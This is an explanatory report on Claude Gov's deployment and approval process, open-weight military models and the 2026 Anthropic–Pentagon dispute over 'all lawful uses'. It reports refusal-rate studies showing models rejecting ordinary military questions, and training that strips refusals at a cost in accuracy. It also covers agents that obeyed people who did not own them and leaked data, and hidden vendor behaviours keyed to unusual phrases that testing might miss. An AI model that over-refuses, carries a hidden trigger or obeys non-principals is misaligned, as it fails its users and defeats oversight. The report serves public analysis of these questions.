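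Neither that account nor the court's summary explains what Anthropic changed, and the court did not say whether the refusals came from a classifier or from the model's training. If they came from a classifier, Anthropic could have adjusted it for one customer without changing the model. If they came from training, the CDC would have needed a different model or instructions that made the existing one more likely to answer.

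Government lawyers later cited the incident repeatedly as a reason to distrust Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing to suggest that the CDC thought Anthropic had introduced the limits maliciously or negligently, or that the CDC was unhappy with the solution. The court did not cite any statement from the CDC, but the government had good reason to produce a complaint from the agency if one existed. The facts better fit the ordinary explanation that the CDC was asking specialist questions of a model trained for the public.

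### What the Pentagon's usage policy allowed

Anthropic's public policy bans exploiting cyber vulnerabilities and watching people without their consent. Intelligence agencies do both, so the company wrote an addendum for government customers, which at first mainly allowed analysis of foreign intelligence. By January 2026, the version for the Pentagon's platform partners also allowed offensive cyber operations and "certain intelligence collection". Collection goes further than analysis because the agency uses the model to obtain information about people as well as to interpret what it already holds.

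Anthropic's two red lines remained throughout, but public descriptions of the one on autonomous weapons vary. The court's order describes it as "lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic added "without human oversight" in its complaint, and referred to "fully autonomous weapons" in a February 2026 statement. These wordings could lead to different answers about whether the red line covers a weapon that chooses its own target while an officer watches and can stop it. The exact wording of the Pentagon's addendum would matter in such a case, but the court's order does not reproduce it.

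The companies that delivered Claude to the Pentagon were the ones that agreed to this policy. According to Anthropic, the Pentagon itself did not object to the restrictions when it began using Claude Gov, and later expanded its use of the models. But in the autumn of 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, another Pentagon AI platform, the Pentagon asked for an "all lawful uses" clause in place of the restrictions.

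Claude Gov's monitor does not help Anthropic enforce the policy, because Anthropic cannot read the risk scores and the monitor cannot stop a request. The scores could help the customer find an employee who was misusing the system, if someone there reviewed them.

### How the Pentagon approves a new version

Anthropic described the approval process in its sworn declarations, and the court accepted the description. It works as follows:

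1. Anthropic trains a complete new model and supplies it to the Pentagon or to a main contractor.
2. The cloud provider and the Pentagon run security tests and their own evaluations. They give the model prompts that imitate the work they have in mind for it.
3. Anthropic responds to feedback and requests from the Pentagon.
4. The Pentagon decides whether and when to put the model into operational use.
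5. The approved model stays as it is. It does not learn from the prompts it receives, and Anthropic cannot send it changes.
6. When the Pentagon wants a newer version, the process starts again with another complete model.

The Pentagon can therefore find unwanted refusals before anyone depends on the model. If Claude Gov refused to estimate the blast damage from a common bomb, testers who asked about common bombs would notice. They could then send the model back or accept it with the fault.

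Rare refusals are harder to find. As Anthropic explained in its complaint, a model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can get different answers. If a model refuses 1% of requests of a certain kind, a tester who tries 100 of them has a 37% chance of seeing no refusal (0.99¹⁰⁰). With 500 requests, the chance falls below 1%. Testers can run that many requests for a few important tasks, but hardly for every question that thousands of analysts might ask.

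Freezing an approved version of the model protects the military from the vendor suddenly making it more cautious, which can happen on a commercial service. But the military also misses any improvements Anthropic makes for its other customers until the Pentagon has tested and approved a replacement.

### What Anthropic can do after delivery

Anthropic said in its appeal brief that it could influence how its models work for the Pentagon "only prior to operational deployment". After deployment, it said, it has no "back door or remote kill switch", its staff cannot log in to change or disable a running model, and it cannot operate any classifier or other monitoring system.

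The Pentagon did not always accept this. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, led the negotiations with Anthropic and also wrote the Pentagon's assessment of the risk the company posed. On March 17, 2026, he told the California court in a declaration that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. In his next declaration there, a week later, he dropped the claim and discussed only the risk from new versions.

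The claim came up again in the parallel case, where Michael filed a declaration listing ways Anthropic could affect its models before and after delivery. The declaration mentioned Anthropic engineers with security clearances. Anthropic replied that such engineers would get access only if the Pentagon granted it, and would then work for the Pentagon under its supervision.

This answer slightly qualifies the statement that Anthropic has no access. The company cannot reach a deployed model on its own initiative, but the Pentagon can invite Anthropic's staff in, and an engineer there to fix a fault might well see how people are using the model. This is far from being able to interfere in secret, but it means that the separation between vendor and model depends on the customer's choices as well as on the network.

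Before the August 2026 ruling, the government told the California court that real-time access was not its "true concern". Its remaining argument was that Anthropic might secretly alter a model before handing it over. The disagreement was over whether the Pentagon's tests would catch a deliberate alteration. Nobody disputes that a vendor's training shapes a model's behaviour before delivery.

The court noted that the government had offered no evidence that they would not, and had not claimed to find any wrongdoing in its own audit of Anthropic's existing technology. Those are good reasons to reject an accusation against one company, but they do not establish that testing would catch hidden behaviour in general. Prompts that imitate normal work are well suited to finding faults that appear in normal work, but a vendor could make a hidden behaviour depend on an unusual phrase that no tester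 would think to try. The court observed that many defence software suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions past the Pentagon. Any closed model carries the same risk, whatever its vendor's views on autonomous weapons.

### How firm the evidence is

Most of what the public knows about Claude Gov comes from sworn declarations by two Anthropic executives, its chief science officer and Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. The court called most of the facts in the declarations undisputed, which means the government offered no evidence against them. The judge decided the case without a trial, and no independent expert inspected the systems.

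The government relied on Ramasamy's description of the Pentagon's testing in its request for judgment. The Pentagon knows how it tests models, so the government's reliance on that description is better confirmation than a failure to object would be.

| Claim | Where it comes from | Government's position |
|---|---|---|
| The four agreements had $200 million ceilings | The Pentagon's announcement and award notices | Its own figures |
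| The Pentagon has used Claude Gov since March 2025 | Anthropic's sworn declarations | Did not dispute it |
| The Pentagon's usage policy always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | Anthropic's sworn declarations | Did not dispute it, and asked Anthropic to remove both bans |
| Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each version | Anthropic's sworn declarations | Relied on the same description |
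| Anthropic cannot read the monitor's scores, and the monitor cannot block requests | Anthropic's sworn declarations | Did not dispute it in the California case |
| Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a deployed model | Anthropic's sworn declarations | Disputed it in March and April 2026; offered the California court no evidence against it |
| Claude Gov refuses less than commercial Claude | Anthropic's announcement and complaint | No public test results |

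The last claim in the table matters most to an analyst and has the weakest public support. It is believable, because agencies asked for the change and kept using the models. But nobody outside the classified networks can put the same questions to Claude and Claude Gov and count the refusals. The Pentagon's test results would help, but they are not public. Outsiders also cannot check how Palantir's system instructions affect the answers, or which version of Claude Gov a particular command is running. Somebody in the government or at a contractor can presumably read the monitor's risk scores, but the court did not say who, or whether anyone acts on a high score.

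## Open-weight models that militaries modify themselves, 2024 to 2026

When the Pentagon wants Claude Gov to refuse less, it has to ask Anthropic to train another version. A military that starts from an open-weight model can make the change itself or hire a contractor. The vendor does not approve the use, cannot monitor it and cannot take the model back, so only the licence limits what the military may do.

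American contractors and Chinese military researchers have both built on Meta's Llama models, and Russian developers reportedly have too. Having a model's weights does not by itself remove its refusals. EdgeRunner AI, an American company that sells models to the armed forces, trained a model on 1.6 million records of military material, but it still refused nearly all the difficult questions that army veterans wrote for it.

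### What the vendor can no longer do

In 2026 a group of Russian developers used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. Anthropic found and blocked nine linked accounts, according to Militarnyi's *Russians Used Claude to Develop Software for Drone Swarms* (2026). By then the group had a system whose target categories included "human" and which, by Anthropic's account, could select targets and order strikes without an operator. Anthropic thought the developers were probably freelancers, and could not verify their claim that Russia's defence ministry had helped pay for the work.

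Anthropic was late to block the group's accounts, but it was able to block them. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, the vendor would have had no accounts to block and would never have seen the prompts.

Like a vendor that publishes its weights, Anthropic cannot monitor or switch off a copy of Claude Gov after delivering it. But Anthropic had to agree to the delivery, and the Pentagon still needs Anthropic for the next version. A vendor that publishes its weights gives up both the power to refuse delivery and the leverage that comes from supplying the next version.

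A licence can still restrict how a military uses an open-weight model. Llama's licence includes restrictions, but OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't ban military use. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, points out that a ban is hard to enforce once the model is public (RSIS, 2025). The vendor has to find out about the breach, identify who is responsible and take them to a court that will hear the case, and winning would not delete the copies people already have.

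### Llama in American and Chinese hands

The contractor Scale AI announced Defense Llama on November 4, 2024, the same day that Meta waived its ban on military use for US agencies and their suppliers. According to Scale AI's *Defense Llama* (2024), the company had trained Llama 3 further for work such as planning military or intelligence operations and understanding an adversary's vulnerabilities. DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils ‘Defense Llama’ large language model for national security users* (2024) reported that officials were already trying the model in several classified environments.

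DefenseScoop also wrote that Scale had spent the past year configuring and training the model. If so, Scale began the work while Meta's public policy still prohibited it. Meta may have given permission privately, and it had little reason to object because it was an investor in Scale (Fortune, 2024). In June 2025, Meta raised its stake to 49% in a $14 billion deal, according to Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025). By September, Scale had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $100 million.

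Scale offers Defense Llama only inside its own platform, Donovan, in controlled government environments, so the military's freedom to change the model presumably depends on its contract with Scale. In cases like this, the armed forces depend on a contractor instead of an AI laboratory. The contractor is likely to be more accommodating because military work is a large part of its business.

Chinese researchers used Llama without a waiver to build a tool called ChatBIT. Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024), a Reuters report, describes their paper, which was written by six researchers from three institutions, two of which are under the People's Liberation Army's leading research body. Reuters described the tool as having potential military applications, which does not mean it was in service. The breach of Llama's terms came to light because the researchers published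 their work, and a military that kept such a project quiet would probably have gone unnoticed.

Meta's ban therefore stopped neither project. In September 2025 Meta widened its waiver again. Its *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025) lists Scale AI and EdgeRunner AI among the companies that would supply Llama-based products to allied governments.

### American military models after Defense Llama

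EdgeRunner AI builds models small enough to run on equipment with no internet connection. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) describes a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b that EdgeRunner trained on military documents and websites. On four sets of questions about military subjects such as combat medicine and cyber operations, the model matched or beat GPT-5 in nearly every comparison. But EdgeRunner wrote the tests, and the results do not show that the model equals GPT-5 at other work. A second model, EdgeRunner Medium, is based on Mistral Small 3.2, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral.

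Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* (2026) lists EdgeRunner AI's contracts or research agreements with Special Operations Command and with the school that trains Army special forces. EdgeRunner was also working with the Navy to put its software on submarines and warships, and with Lockheed Martin on the Army's new command and control system. In April 2026, the company announced a Space Force contract in *EdgeRunner Wins Contract with U.S. Space Force*.

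In August 2026 the company and the Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center announced EdgeRunner-Camo, a model trained on Army data for use on air-gapped equipment. They said it made up to 37% fewer errors on six new Army tests, which they had created themselves, according to Intelligence Community News' *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate*. The announcement does not name the base model, which would matter to an officer choosing between products because a model can inherit most of its refusals from its base.

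Scale AI has moved beyond Llama. In *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (December 1, 2026), the company says it is further training open models for a Department of War customer to speed up intelligence work. The post is mainly about Nemotron, NVIDIA's family of open models.

### Reported Russian use

Russia is the least certain case. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, has published two papers on it. The summary of *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* states that Russian developers are adapting Llama, Mistral, the Chinese model Qwen and others for military use, on servers they control. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* adds the Chinese model DeepSeek to the list.

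Both papers draw on official documents and more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, so they are better sourced than most accounts. But the body of the first paper makes weaker claims about language models than its summary does. Its evidence for which models Russian teams use comes largely from the civilian job market, and its author, Kateryna Bondar, predicts that the military "will likely" draw on the same tools. Russian assessments put the military's text-analysis technology at an early experimental stage, and no certified system was in operational use. Most of Russia's working military AI is for other tasks, such as recognising targets in drone footage.

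The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026) reported that Russian businesses are also turning to Chinese models, which cost less and can run on domestic infrastructure. This use is civilian, but if Bondar is right that Russia's military tools will develop from its civilian ones, American licences will matter even less there because the developers will not be using American models.

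### How often models refuse military questions

The most detailed public measurements are in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026). FitzGerald, Bates and their co-authors all work for EdgeRunner AI, which sells models meant to refuse less.

US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the special forces, wrote the main set of 221 questions without help from AI. EdgeRunner asked them for realistic, common requests that a model might treat as unsafe. The researchers tested 31 public models and three of the company's own on these questions.

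To count refusals, the researchers first used a program to search each answer for phrases such as "I can't". If it found one, a second language model classified the answer as a refusal on safety grounds, an evasion (a vague reply or a change of subject) or an admission that the tested model did not know. The researchers counted blank replies separately because these probably came from software around the tested model, which is easier to remove than trained behaviour.

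| Model | Answered | Evaded | Refused | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 6.2% | 25.8% | 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 6.5% | 33.5% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 3.0% | 54.6% | 0% |
| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 12.8% | 45.1% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.2% | 12.8% | 45.1% | 2.1% |
| MiniMax M2 | 8.7% | 21.3% | 69.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 0.6% | 95.2% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.0% | 0% | 97.0% | 0% |
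| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 1.8% | 0% | 98.2% | 0% |
| EdgeRunner Medium | 63.7% | 2.1% | 33.8% | 0% |
| EdgeRunner 20B | 3.0% | 0.3% | 96.7% | 0% |
| EdgeRunner 20B, modified to refuse less | 69.5% | 1.5% | 29.0% | 0% |

(Some rows add up to less than 100% because a few answers pleaded lack of knowledge.)

Open-weight models were not consistently more willing to answer than closed ones. DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss-20b, both open-weight, were near opposite ends of the range.

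EdgeRunner 20B's maker gave the model a great deal of military knowledge but left its refusals almost exactly as OpenAI had set them. This result is more believable because it is awkward for the company. A buyer who assumes that a "military" model will answer military questions could find that it refuses them.

The true number of evasions may be higher than the table shows, because the program counted a reply as an answer unless it contained one of the listed phrases. The researchers tried having a model judge every reply, but it wrongly marked many full answers as refusals. The verdicts of three different judge models later agreed at least 98.6% of the time. The judges could still share the same mistakes, and the researchers had yet to check them against answers labelled by people.

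These rates are also weak evidence of how often models refuse ordinary military work, because the veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse. When the researchers had other models write 1,500 variations on the questions, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 29% of them, compared with 45% of the originals, and DeepSeek R1 refused 9%, compared with 26%. Defense One nevertheless reported that well-known models reject commanders' orders "some 98 percent of the time", which was the rate on the veterans' questions for the model that refused most often.

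*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found almost no refusals. The researchers, at Virginia Tech, tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics regulations. Three commercial models drafted the questions from the official texts, and people checked them. No model refused more than 1.7% of the questions, even though the researchers counted any reply that did not pick an option as a refusal.

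They had also reviewed the questions by hand to avoid violent content, and a multiple-choice question about a published rule is easy to answer. A typical question asks what limits an attack that would probably kill 15 civilians. This doesn't contradict EdgeRunner's results, because models readily state the rule on civilian casualties but many balk when a soldier asks for help with such an attack.

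The models in the Virginia Tech test refused few questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B declined some about when troops may fire, apparently because of words like "engage" and "hostile intent". Qwen 3 Next 80B declined questions about the law of neutrality, which the researchers attribute to political sensitivity about borders and sovereignty. A military that builds on a foreign model may find that the model refuses questions that are politically sensitive in the country where it was developed.

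An analyst would see a refusal rate between those in the two studies. If one request in twenty resembled the veterans' questions, and a model refused 45% of those and 1% of the rest, it would refuse about 3% of requests overall. The analyst might barely notice the refusals on most days but still be unable to get an answer when it mattered.

Newer models have since replaced those tested in both studies, and vendors can change refusal rates considerably from one version to the next. The Pentagon is also pressing vendors to do so. It asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates", according to records described in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026).

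### What fewer refusals cost in accuracy

Further training and other changes to the weights can reduce refusals. FitzGerald and colleagues modified EdgeRunner 20B in this way and repeated the company's ten military tests. The version in the table, which answered 69.5% of the veterans' questions, scored 2% lower on those tests on average. That seems a small loss, though the same version did 13% worse on a public test of common misconceptions.

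Further modification got the model to answer 93% of the questions, but with a much larger loss on the military tests, averaging 14%. These losses are relative, so a model that had scored 80% would drop to about 69%. One version that was modified even more heavily lost 34% on the military tests and answered only 83% of the questions.

The damage also varied by subject. One version that answered about 80% of the veterans' questions did as well as before on one set of questions for combat medics, but lost 16% on questions about the C-130 transport aircraft. The researchers found no clear pattern in the new mistakes, only that the model's reasoning was wrong more often. A unit that tested its modified model only on first aid would have missed that it had become less reliable about aircraft.

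FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that a military needs a model that never had the unwanted safety training. This is plausible, since there would be no such training to undo. But their employer sells something close to this, and they report no results from a model built that way. EdgeRunner Medium, the closest model they tested, still refused a third of the questions.

### How far behind open models are

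The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on December 3, 2026, as Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) put the gap for open models at six to seven months.

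The six-month figure probably applies to the Pentagon, because it is unlikely to put a Chinese model on a classified network. Russia does not share that reluctance, so it can start from a better open model than the American armed forces can.

The six-month gap may matter less to the Pentagon, which has to test each version first and so doesn't run the newest closed models either. But Raschka's comparison covers the best open models of any size, and a model that has to fit on a laptop or a submarine's own computers will usually be smaller and weaker than those.

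The gap also varies greatly with the task. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) compared Claude models with open ones, including Kimi K3, the version before K3.1 Pro. When the models estimated where people lived from a week of their Twitter posts, Kimi K3 had a median error of 26 km, against 20 km for the best Claude model. When the models wrote software to steer a simulated drone into a vehicle, Claude Opus 5's software hit the vehicle on 20% of 540 launches and Kimi K3's on 1.6%.

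Anthropic sells closed models and used these results to argue for safeguards like its own. The drone test also took place entirely in simulation. Still, the results suggest that a military using an open model instead of a closed one would lose very little performance on some intelligence work but a lot on difficult engineering.

### What the military gains and what it takes on

The clearest advantage of a small open model is that it can run offline. A submarine crew cannot rely on a link to a data centre, and a closed vendor is unlikely to hand over weights for every ship. An open model also gives its users control, and EdgeRunner was able to change what its own model refused without asking OpenAI.

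Open weights improve continuity mainly when the military wants a better model, because a delivered copy of Claude Gov also keeps running. To upgrade a closed model, the military has to go back to the same vendor, perhaps during a dispute, whereas it can choose a new open-weight base from any company that publishes one, as EdgeRunner did when it used Mistral's model as well as OpenAI's. The military still depends on some company continuing to publish good open-weight models.

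In return, the military or its contractor takes over work that a vendor would otherwise do. The vendor ran its safety tests on the model it released, and the results may not hold after the weights are changed. Because EdgeRunner's changes affected accuracy unevenly, the military or its contractor should test each new version on every task that matters, including tasks unrelated to the changes. A large command might manage this testing, but a small unit with a downloaded model probably would not.

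A military that removes refusals may also lose some that it wants. FitzGerald and colleagues themselves recommend removing only the behaviour that interferes with a mission and keeping many of the protections, such as those against harassment, deception and the exposure of personal details. If a clerk with a grudge asked for the home addresses of everyone in the unit, most commanders would prefer the model to refuse. Defense One describes a study by researchers from Harvard, MIT and elsewhere in which software agents built on Claude or Kimi refused too little, obeying people who did not own them and giving away sensitive information.

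A customer that holds the weights can restore such protections by training the model or adding a classifier. Scale AI has tried training Nemotron. For each risk, it wrote one request that the model should decline and a similar, legitimate one that it should complete, so that a model could not pass the test by refusing everything. Scale AI, which sells the retraining, says that the retrained models kept their general ability. For a military customer, the harder job would be deciding which requests the model should decline and which it should complete, a decision that the vendor of a closed model usually makes.

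## The dispute over "all lawful uses", December 2025 to March 2026

The Pentagon could not make that decision alone for Claude, because changing the terms of use required Anthropic's consent. The two sides negotiated from the autumn of 2025 until March 4, 2026. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon would not accept either ban, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products.

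The emails between the two negotiators became court evidence, and The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) quotes from the set released on June 30. Two of the Pentagon's accusations against Anthropic depend on what people said aloud, which is harder to establish.

### The demand and the December meeting

The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a platform meant for the Pentagon's three million staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic had never offered any customer a model without a usage policy, according to its appeal brief.

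Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, described his reasons in a podcast interview, and the military blogger CDR Salamander (2026) published a transcript in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*. Michael said that when he took over the Pentagon's AI work, he read the existing contracts and found 25 pages of restrictions, which he said barred using AI to manage a battlefield or defend against a missile attack. The contract text is not public, so outsiders cannot check his description.

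Michael met Anthropic's leaders on December 4 and apparently asked whether the Pentagon could use Claude against hypersonic missiles flying towards the United States. The two sides have disputed the answer ever since. Starting that day, Michael and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also exchanged emails and draft contract language.

### Hegseth's memorandum of January 9

Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand on Anthropic a rule for every vendor in a January 9 memorandum (Department of War, 2026). Most of the memorandum is about adopting AI faster. The passage on vendors is near the end, under a heading about replacing "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism", and covers contracts and training.

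Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into any contract through which the department buys AI services. The order appears to cover contracts with integrators such as Palantir as well as with the vendors.

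Hegseth barred models with ideological "tuning" that "interferes with their ability to provide objectively truthful responses". Tuning usually means the further training that also produces most refusals. He gave the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office 90 days to write benchmarks for "model objectivity", which would become a main criterion for buying models. He did not define ideology or objectivity.

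The passage on tuning does not literally forbid refusals, since a model can decline to plan a strike without giving the user false information. But officials could write an objectivity benchmark that counts refusals as failures. Hegseth treated ideology and limits on military use as one subject in remarks that month, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. He wanted AI "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications", and added that it "will not be woke".

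In a published letter to Hegseth, Senator Warren treated the memorandum as the reason AI companies had to renegotiate their contracts. That may be true of other companies, but the Pentagon had made its demand of Anthropic months earlier. The memorandum probably made compromise harder, because any exception for Anthropic would now break a rule Hegseth had set for the whole department.

### What Anthropic gave up and what it kept

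In January, after weeks of silence, Michael wrote to Amodei that he hoped to hear a "revised POV". Amodei kept to his position in a long email on January 15. He explained Anthropic's proposed limits and said they came from its knowledge of how its models behave and fail. He wrote that Anthropic was not second-guessing how the Pentagon runs its operations.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic agreed to eliminate most of its restrictions. The court did not list them or date each concession, so it is unclear how many Anthropic had made by then. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, published on February 27, Anthropic said it supported every lawful national security use except the two it had named. Those terms would have allowed the Pentagon to use Claude to plan an air strike or break into a foreign government's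 network.

Anthropic had also narrowed its ban on autonomous weapons. A spokesman told Semafor that every version of the contract language the company proposed would have allowed missile defence and similar uses. Michael's claim that he found a ban on missile defence is consistent with this, because he was describing the existing contract, which the proposals would have replaced.

Michael called the proposed limits "just not workable" and offered Anthropic "one more chance to align on core principles". He also rejected any distinction between defensive and offensive weapons. He had a point, because software that identifies an incoming missile and aims a laser at it might also help to shoot down an airliner. An exception for defence would require somebody to define defence and apply the definition to each weapon.

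In another email Michael asked Anthropic to trust the Pentagon and its principle of all lawful uses. Amodei objected to that principle because American law permits some domestic surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

Both sides also argued in public. In January, Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI within democracies. The press quoted Hegseth as saying that the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Both negotiators complained in their emails about the public argument.

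### The ultimatum, the refusal and the orders

On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei at the Pentagon. The other officials in the room included Hegseth's deputy, the department's top lawyer and Michael, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, attended and has given the fullest account of the meeting. The government did not dispute her account in court.

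By her account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he said other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Or he might make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence.

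*The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a 'liar' with a 'God complex'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had sent what it called its "best and final" offer. Amodei told Michael that the draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines". On February 26, Amodei publicly refused, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The company was still willing to negotiate, according to O'Brien (2026).

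At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump wrote on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it would have six months to phase it out. He threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" to make Anthropic comply if it was unhelpful during that time, with civil and criminal consequences.

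A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He said no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred a company that made boots for the Army from using Claude to answer customer emails. Hegseth said Anthropic would continue serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Anthropic said that day that neither the Pentagon nor the White House had contacted it directly about the state of the talks.

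Agencies with no military role acted at once. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude that day, and the housing finance regulator said it was ending all use of Anthropic's products. Within a week the Department of Veterans Affairs had also suspended access.

The formal letter, which arrived on March 4, was narrower than Hegseth's post. It excluded Anthropic from contracts involving national security systems. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers that the letter affected only their use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts.

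On the morning of March 4, Michael sent Amodei new contract language. "I think we are very close here," he wrote, and said he was running out of time. They did not reach an agreement, and Anthropic sued on March 9. The federal court in California later ruled the orders unlawful, but the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld a parallel designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). OpenAI, meanwhile, had made its own agreement with the Pentagon.

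### The Pentagon's case

Michael's main argument was about authority. When the Pentagon buys an aircraft from Boeing or Lockheed, he said, the manufacturer does not decide where it may fly. Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, but not the head of an AI company. The America First Policy Institute, the only outside group to file a brief for the government in the Washington case, makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. It holds that decisions about the conduct of war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public.

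Amodei agreed with much of this. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that it may choose contractors who share its vision. That authority let the Pentagon refuse Anthropic's terms and buy elsewhere, but it does not by itself show that Anthropic had to sell on the Pentagon's terms.

The comparison with aircraft also helps Michael less than it first seems to. Aircraft makers set limits, such as a maximum speed, because they know where the machine fails, and Amodei's January email described Anthropic's limits in much the same way. But an air force can knowingly exceed a manufacturer's limit in an emergency, whereas Anthropic wanted a contract that forbade exceeding its limits. Its limit on surveillance also mostly didn't depend on where the model fails, since Claude might be very good at surveillance.

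The Pentagon's practical argument is stronger. "You can't lead tactical ops by exception," a Pentagon official told Semafor. CDR Salamander recalled planning operations in Kabul for the NATO-led force, in which each country set its own limits on what its troops could do. He gave the example of a district with 2,500 troops, only 100 of whom a commander could send into combat. Similarly, staff at a headquarters that used several AI models with different rules would have to remember, possibly under attack, which model they could use for which task.

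This argument works even if each vendor's limits are sensible, and it explains why Michael wanted the same terms from every vendor. It is stronger against 25 pages of restrictions than against the two restrictions that were left. An officer in a battle would rarely have to ask whether a request amounted to mass surveillance of Americans. The ban on autonomous weapons would come up more often, and then it would matter how the contract defined those weapons.

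Pentagon officials also argued that existing law was enough. The official who spoke to Semafor said that the dispute had nothing to do with using Claude for surveillance or autonomous weapons, and that the department must obey the law regardless of Anthropic's policy. But if the Pentagon wanted neither use, the two bans would hardly have restricted it. The Pentagon's best reply is that other vendors would then have asked for their own exceptions.

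Anthropic was also poorly placed to judge the effect of its limits. Amodei wrote that, to the company's knowledge, the two exceptions had not held back the military's use of its models. But Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude, so it knew only what its customers and partners had told it.

### Anthropic's case

Amodei's argument about surveillance concerned a gap in the law that lets the government buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, and until recently no agency had enough analysts to piece together the lives of millions of people. Amodei argued that AI can do this automatically and on a huge scale, which would make a practice that is already legal far more intrusive.

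In his emails he also raised a technical concern that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology sided with Anthropic on surveillance. In their brief to the appeals court, they described how widely the Pentagon and other agencies already collect data and warned of the dangers of applying AI tools to it (ACLU and CDT, 2026).

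One objection is that Congress should close the gap, not a company. Amodei largely agrees, and he called on Congress to act in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026). An essay in Lawfare, which covers national security law, likewise argued that a defence secretary and the head of a start-up should not settle such rules by haggling. That is a good reason for legislation, but vendors still have to decide what to sign in the meantime. An "all lawful uses" clause would have let the Pentagon use Claude for any surveillance that the outdated law permits.

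Amodei objected to using current models in fully autonomous weapons, by which he meant weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. He argued that the most advanced models were not reliable enough to control such weapons and that adequate safeguards did not exist. He did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle. He called partly autonomous ones, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy, and wrote that fully autonomous ones might prove critical too. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

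The Pentagon can answer that "all lawful uses" would not require it to put Claude in a weapon. It tests each version of Claude before using it, and it knows far more about weapons than Anthropic does. Commanders also have a strong reason to avoid a weapon that might fire on their own troops.

Hegseth's memorandum weakens that answer. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning that a model may not behave entirely as people intended. He wanted new models in use within 30 days of their public release. He also set up a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements that are not in statute. Officials could therefore suspend the Pentagon's own testing rules even if a vendor was relying on them.

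Still, an argument from reliability justifies only a temporary ban. Models have improved since February 2026 and will keep improving. If Anthropic meant to lift the ban once Claude was reliable enough, the Pentagon needed to know what level of performance Anthropic would require and who would judge whether Claude had reached it. Amodei specified neither in his public statement.

### Did Anthropic ask for an approval role?

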